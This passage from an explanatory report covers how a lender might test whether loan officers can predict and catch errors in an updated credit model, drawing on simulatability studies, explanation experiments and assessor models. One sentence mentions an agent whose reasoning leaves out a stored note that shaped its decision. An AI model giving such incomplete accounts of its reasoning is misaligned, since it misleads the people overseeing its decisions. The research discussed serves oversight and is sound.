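Refusals for insufficient salary appear to have fallen by more than a quarter, although no decision has changed. Because eight of the 20 cases came from "insufficient salary", no sum of the new tags reproduces the old categories. If all 20 had come from "insufficient job stability", the lender could have added the two tags together and compared the total with earlier years. The lender should have officers tag a sample of files under both lists to estimate how many cases moved between each pair of tags. It should also save the version of the list with every explanation.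 A change in a definition, such as raising the debt limit from £8,000 to £9,000, needs a new version even if the tag keeps its name.

The revised list also complicates training. If old files are tagged "insufficient job stability" and new ones "irregular income" for the same kind of applicant, the model will learn both reasons for one situation. The lender has to retag the affected files or leave their reasons out of training. It should also apply the closeness penalty only to the total probability of refusal. The old version gives "irregular income" no probability, so training the new version to match the old one's probability for each reason would pull it back towards the old list.

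Yan and colleagues' results suggest that adding categories makes it harder to keep a model's decisions consistent across updates. When they doubled the number of image categories from 500 to 1,000, 8.1% of the test images from the original categories became negative flips, meaning the old model classified them correctly and the new one did not. Their best single-model method reduced this only to 7.1%. Doubling the categories is a far larger change than adding one reason, but some disruption is unavoidable when a new category takes over cases from old ones.

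The same problem can arise inside a concept bottleneck, a model that first predicts concepts people have named and then bases its decision on them. *Learning New Concepts, Remembering the Old* (2024) and *CI-CBM* (2026) adapt such models to continual learning. The model has to learn new material without losing concepts it learned earlier. Measuring accuracy on the final decision is not enough to check this because, as *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) points out, a model can sustain its performance while its internal representations shift. The paper studies features found by sparse autoencoders, which only approximate human concepts, but the same could happen to a concept with a human name. If a lender's model predicts "stable employment" as a step towards its decision, the lender should keep a fixed set of files that officers have tagged for that concept and check how accurately the model predicts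 those tags after every update. If the definition changes, the officers will have to retag the files, and the new accuracy figures will not be comparable with the old ones.

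## Testing before release whether people can predict and understand the system

Under its update plan, the lender tests each version's accuracy and counts the decisions it changes. A version can pass both tests even if no loan officer can predict which applicants it will refuse. The lender has to test whether officers can by showing them applications and asking which ones the version will refuse.

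### The forward-simulation test

In a forward-simulation test, people see a case and predict the system's decision. At the lender, each officer might study 20 practice applications along with the model's decisions, then predict its decisions on 20 new ones. One group also sees an explanation of each practice decision, and a control group doesn't. If $a_1$ and $a_0$ are the shares of decisions that the two groups predict correctly, the gain from the explanations is

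$$G = a_1 - a_0$$

Suppose officers with explanations get 70% right and the control group gets 62%. The explanations then account for only 8 points of the 70%.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, also used a counterfactual test, in which people see a case, the decision and its explanation, then predict the decision on an altered version of the case. This test suits applicants, who want to know what would change the answer. Under the rule that income minus half of debt must reach 25, the applicant with an income of 28 and a debt of 10 falls short. A good explanation should let her predict that cutting her debt to 6 would be enough and cutting it to 7 would not.

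Hase and Bansal set four rules for such tests, and no earlier study had followed them all. One rule is that people must predict cases other than the ones they saw explained, because an explanation can give away the answer. The lender's reason tags would give it away, since only refusals carry the tag "too much existing debt". Another is that the test must include a comparison without explanations. A third is that everyone must answer every case, because otherwise an explanation that helps with only a few cases could look better than it is.

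The test must also include as many cases that the model gets wrong as cases it gets right. Otherwise, an officer who is good at judging borrowers could score well without knowing anything about the model. The lender could choose past loans so that the model would approve half and refuse half, and so that borrowers repaid half the loans in each group and defaulted on the rest. Someone who always answered "approve", or who knew exactly who had repaid, would then get only 50%. But this mix is artificial, so officers who score 70% on the test may predict a higher or lower share of next month's decisions.

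The result also has a sampling error. If people make $n$ independent predictions and get a share $p$ right, the 95% margin is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If 70% of 200 predictions are correct, the margin of error is 6.4 percentage points. The margin on the gain is wider because both groups contribute error. With 200 predictions in each group, it is 9.3 points, so a measured gain of 8 points could be due to chance. The lender would need nearly 700 predictions per group to reduce the margin to 5 points.

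Even these margins are too narrow if ten officers make 20 predictions each, because an officer who has understood the model will tend to be right throughout. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two predictions by the same officer, and each officer makes $m$ of them, the 200 predictions are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, that is 69, and the margin on the 70% grows to 10.8 points. The lender would learn more from 40 officers who each predicted five cases.

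### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

An officer who can predict a model may still fail to notice when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online priced New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some people saw the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions. The two models gave the same rounded predictions for all but one of the test apartments, so differences between the groups came almost entirely from how the researchers presented the model.

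People who saw the two-feature model's weights predicted its output best, while those who saw all eight weights did worse than people who saw no weights. A readable model therefore needs few features as well as visible weights, at least for people who are new to it.

Understanding the short model didn't make people better at using it. On ordinary apartments, people who used it followed its predictions no more closely than others followed those of the opaque eight-feature model, although copying them would have made their estimates more accurate on average. The models added $350,000 for each bathroom, so they greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not.

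The result held when the researchers scaled prices down to typical American levels. They suspected that the weights distracted people from the apartment's odd layout, and the last two experiments support this. In one, participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, and those who could see the weights then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the other, a note saying that an apartment was unusual almost eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the weights.

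The evidence on mistakes comes from two unusual apartments and from people who don't price property for a living, so the size of the effect may not carry over to lending. But the lender could easily copy both remedies by having officers record their own view first and by flagging unusual applications. It should also test separately how well officers catch mistakes. It can do this by planting wrong recommendations among the test applications and counting how many the officers overrule. It also has to count the correct recommendations they overrule, because an officer who rejected every recommendation would catch every mistake.

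### Which explanations helped

Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods on 32 students, who made 2,166 predictions about two neural networks. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The first method, LIME, fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around one case. Anchor finds conditions under which the network's answer rarely changes. The prototype method shows a similar training example, and the decision-boundary method shows a series of edits that would reverse the answer. The fifth method is a composite of the other four.

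The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after the students saw explanations. The first two columns combine forward and counterfactual tests, and the last two combine both kinds of data.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Personal records | Forward tests | Counterfactual tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
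| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these changes were statistically significant: LIME on personal records and prototypes in counterfactual tests. Both are tentative, because 20 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would produce about one false positive by chance. The margins of error were about 8 to 13 points, so the experiment may have missed improvements from some of the other methods. The same students also took the test before and after seeing explanations, and in the forward test they studied the practice examples twice. No control group studied the examples twice without explanations, so the second reading may account for some of the change in that test.

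The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a decision. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. The composite received some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve accuracy. A lender that only asked its officers whether they liked an explanation could easily choose one that doesn't help them predict the system's decisions.

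These experiments did not control how faithful the explanations were. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did, by simulating both the data and the AI. Its 200 participants saw curves that the AI had sorted into two classes, with a highlight over the part of each curve that supposedly decided its class. The highlight overlapped the true region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the participant's group. Participants had 20 practice cases with feedback and 20 test cases without it.

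Accuracy was lower at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%, but no lower at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Worse highlights mainly reduced the number of people who worked out the pattern, rather than lowering everyone's score slightly. Even with perfect highlights, only some participants did much better than chance. The lender should therefore look at each officer's score as well as the average. An officer who guesses has a 2% chance of getting at least 15 out of 20 right, so such a score usually means that the officer has learned something.

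Some of Baer and colleagues' participants predicted the AI's decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it used. The lender's officers could make the same mistake if low incomes and high debts go together in the loan file, because they could predict refusals from income even though the model uses debt. The lender can detect this by asking officers to state the rule and by testing them on applicants with low incomes and no debt.

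### Explanations written by language models

Language models can explain their own answers, and researchers have tested whether these explanations help people predict a model's other answers. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that explanations helped people predict a model's output on altered cases when the task was summarising news, but that there was much room for improvement when the task was giving medical suggestions. They suggest that the test may suit skills better than knowledge. A model's account of how it chooses what to put in a summary may apply to the next article, whereas its reason for suggesting one treatment may be little help in predicting its advice on a different illness.

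The form of the explanation matters too. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares models' own written explanations of their decisions with feature scores turned into sentences. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), Hong and Roth found in this comparison that step-by-step reasoning was substantially better for predicting a model's behaviour on altered inputs. Reasoning that predicts most decisions can still be unfaithful in some cases, as when the payslip agent leaves out its stored note.

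Because human testers are expensive, researchers increasingly use language models in their place. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes training two copies of a model's architecture to predict the original's outputs, one with explanations and one without. The paper uses the first copy's gain in accuracy over the second to approximate how useful the explanations are to people, citing a positive correlation between such scores and human evaluations. That correlation is weak evidence, because Hase and Bansal found no link between how people rated explanations and how well they predicted the system, and Baer and colleagues found one only when explanations were fully correct.

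*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* also warns in its subtitle that language models can bypass the explanations. For example, a language model asked to predict another's answer to an arithmetic problem could solve the problem itself and ignore the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both people and language models as judges, first without explanations and then with them, which is a sensible way to check one kind of judge against the other. The lender could use a language model to filter out poor explanations, but should test the rest on officers before release.

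### Forecasting mistakes with a second model

A computer can predict a frozen loan model's decision perfectly by running a copy of the model. Forecasting whether the decision will be right is harder, but engineers can train a second model, called an assessor, to do this from records of where the first one succeeded and failed.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, predicted whether each of 15 language models would answer a test question correctly. They had a language model rate 16,108 questions on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or scientific knowledge each question demands. A nineteenth number recorded how hard the answer was to guess. They then trained a random forest for each of the 15 models to make the prediction from these 19 numbers.

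The scales also give a reason for the forecast. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because the question demands level 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2.

Zhou and colleagues used the AUC to measure how well the forecasts separated questions a model got right from those it got wrong. A forecaster who knew only the model's average accuracy would score 0.5. The assessors averaged 0.84, with more weight on the more accurate models. The typical gap between their predicted success rates and the actual rates was about one percentage point. A language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions also reached an AUC of 0.84, but it took 300 hours to train on a graphics processor, while the assessors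 took four seconds on an ordinary processor.

The assessors' predictions were less accurate on questions unlike those in their training data. For kinds of task they had not seen, the average AUC was 0.81. For entirely new benchmarks (collections of test questions), it was 0.75, and the gap between predicted and actual success rates rose to about four points. The fine-tuned language model's AUC fell further, to 0.69. For forecasts about OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, AUC dropped from 0.85 on familiar material to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to their question set, which lacked some combinations of demands and had too few very hard questions. Language models have improved greatly since then, so the shortage of hard questions is probably more serious now.

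Nature published the research on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). *ADeLe*, a summary by Microsoft, one of the institutions involved, gives a headline result of about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B will perform. The 2025 preprint gives AUCs of 0.88 and 0.87 for these two models on familiar tasks, but an AUC is not the share of forecasts that were right.

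The lender could train an assessor on past loans with known outcomes and use it to decide which applications need an officer. Suppose the loan model errs on 900 of 10,000 applications, and 300 of those errors are among the 1,000 applications where the assessor forecasts the lowest chance that the model is correct. If officers decide those 1,000, the model's error rate on the other 9,000 is 6.7%, compared with 9% overall. Errors on the 1,000 will fall only if officers judge them better than the model does. After a large employer closes, the assessor may be as out of date as the model it assesses.

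### Whether a reliable system needs explanations

People who can predict a system's behavior well may not need to know how it works. Wood (2024) argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that explanations mainly help the engineers who design a weapon or investigate its faults. Soldiers, in Wood's view, need to know when a system will work and when it won't, which they can learn by training with it, much as handlers learn to work with animals. Wood is responding to the International Committee of the Red Cross and the US Department of Defense, which both treat explainability as a factor in responsible military use.

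When an autonomous weapon operates without human supervision, nobody reads its explanations during a mission. A human supervisor has little time to read them in combat, and a bad explanation can mislead. Wood cites Rudin's example of an image classifier whose highlights for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" cover nearly the same parts of a photograph of a dog. He also fears that good explanations would encourage commanders to assign people who have not trained with the particular system. The apartment experiments support part of his case, since people who could see how a model worked were worse at catching a serious mistake.

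His argument is much weaker for people who are subject to a decision. A refused applicant can't train with the lender's model, and she couldn't tell from even a perfect record of reliability whether the lender had used the wrong debt figure in her case. She has a claim to reasons whether or not the officer finds them useful. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that European data-protection law requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in algorithmic decisions.

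Testing also covers only the conditions in the test. If a system makes no mistakes in 3,000 independent cases, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on similar cases is below about 0.1%. That limit doesn't apply to kinds of cases the test left out. Wood accepts that training cannot cover every situation and that such systems will sometimes surprise us. He also sets aside weapons that keep learning in the field. A lender that retrains its model every month has to deal with changes after release, because each update makes some of its officers' experience with the model obsolete.

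Testing can miss a danger entirely. More tests of the pneumonia models on the same records would only have seemed to confirm that asthma was protective. Researchers noticed the error by reading a model's rules. This strongly supports using explanations, but it also fits Wood's view that they belong in design, because the researchers found the problem before any hospital used the model. Explanations also can't guarantee that a system will work as expected in untested conditions, where a post-hoc method may itself be unreliable.

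The dispute is therefore mostly about what people need while a system is in use. Officers who see many cases probably benefit more from practice and warnings about unusual applications than from a detailed explanation of every decision. The lender's engineers need explanations to find faults present in both its training data and its tests, and refused applicants need them to challenge a decision or act on it.

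### A release checklist

After every update, the lender has to repeat the tests it can run on a computer, but it doesn't always have to bring the officers back. It can keep their old predictions and score them against the new version's decisions on the same applications. Each changed decision makes a wrong prediction right or a right one wrong, so if an update changes the decisions behind 4 of 200 predictions, an accuracy of 70% will stay between 68% and 72%. The lender should run a new test with officers if the score falls noticeably, if the changes are concentrated in one group of applicants, or if the explanations have changed.

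| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show | After an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on recent loans kept out of training | The average error rate on similar applicants | Which decisions are wrong, or how the model treats new kinds of applicant | Repeat |
| Churn against the version in use | How many decisions change, and for whom | Whether the changes are improvements | Repeat |
| Agreement test on explanations | Whether changing a stated factor has the stated effect | Whether people understand the explanation, or what it omits | Repeat |
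| Forward simulation with officers | How well these officers predict decisions on these kinds of case | Whether they know the real reason, or would notice a mistake | Rescore old predictions; repeat if the score falls or explanations change |
| Counterfactual simulation with applicants | Whether people can tell which changes would reverse a refusal | Whether the next version will honour those changes | Repeat if the rule or the letter changes |
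| Planted mistakes | How often officers overrule bad and good recommendations | Whether they would catch a kind of mistake nobody planted | Repeat if the pattern of errors or the screen layout changes |
| Assessor's forecasts | Which familiar kinds of case are most likely to go wrong | Reliable odds for cases unlike its training records | Retrain on the new version's results and repeat |
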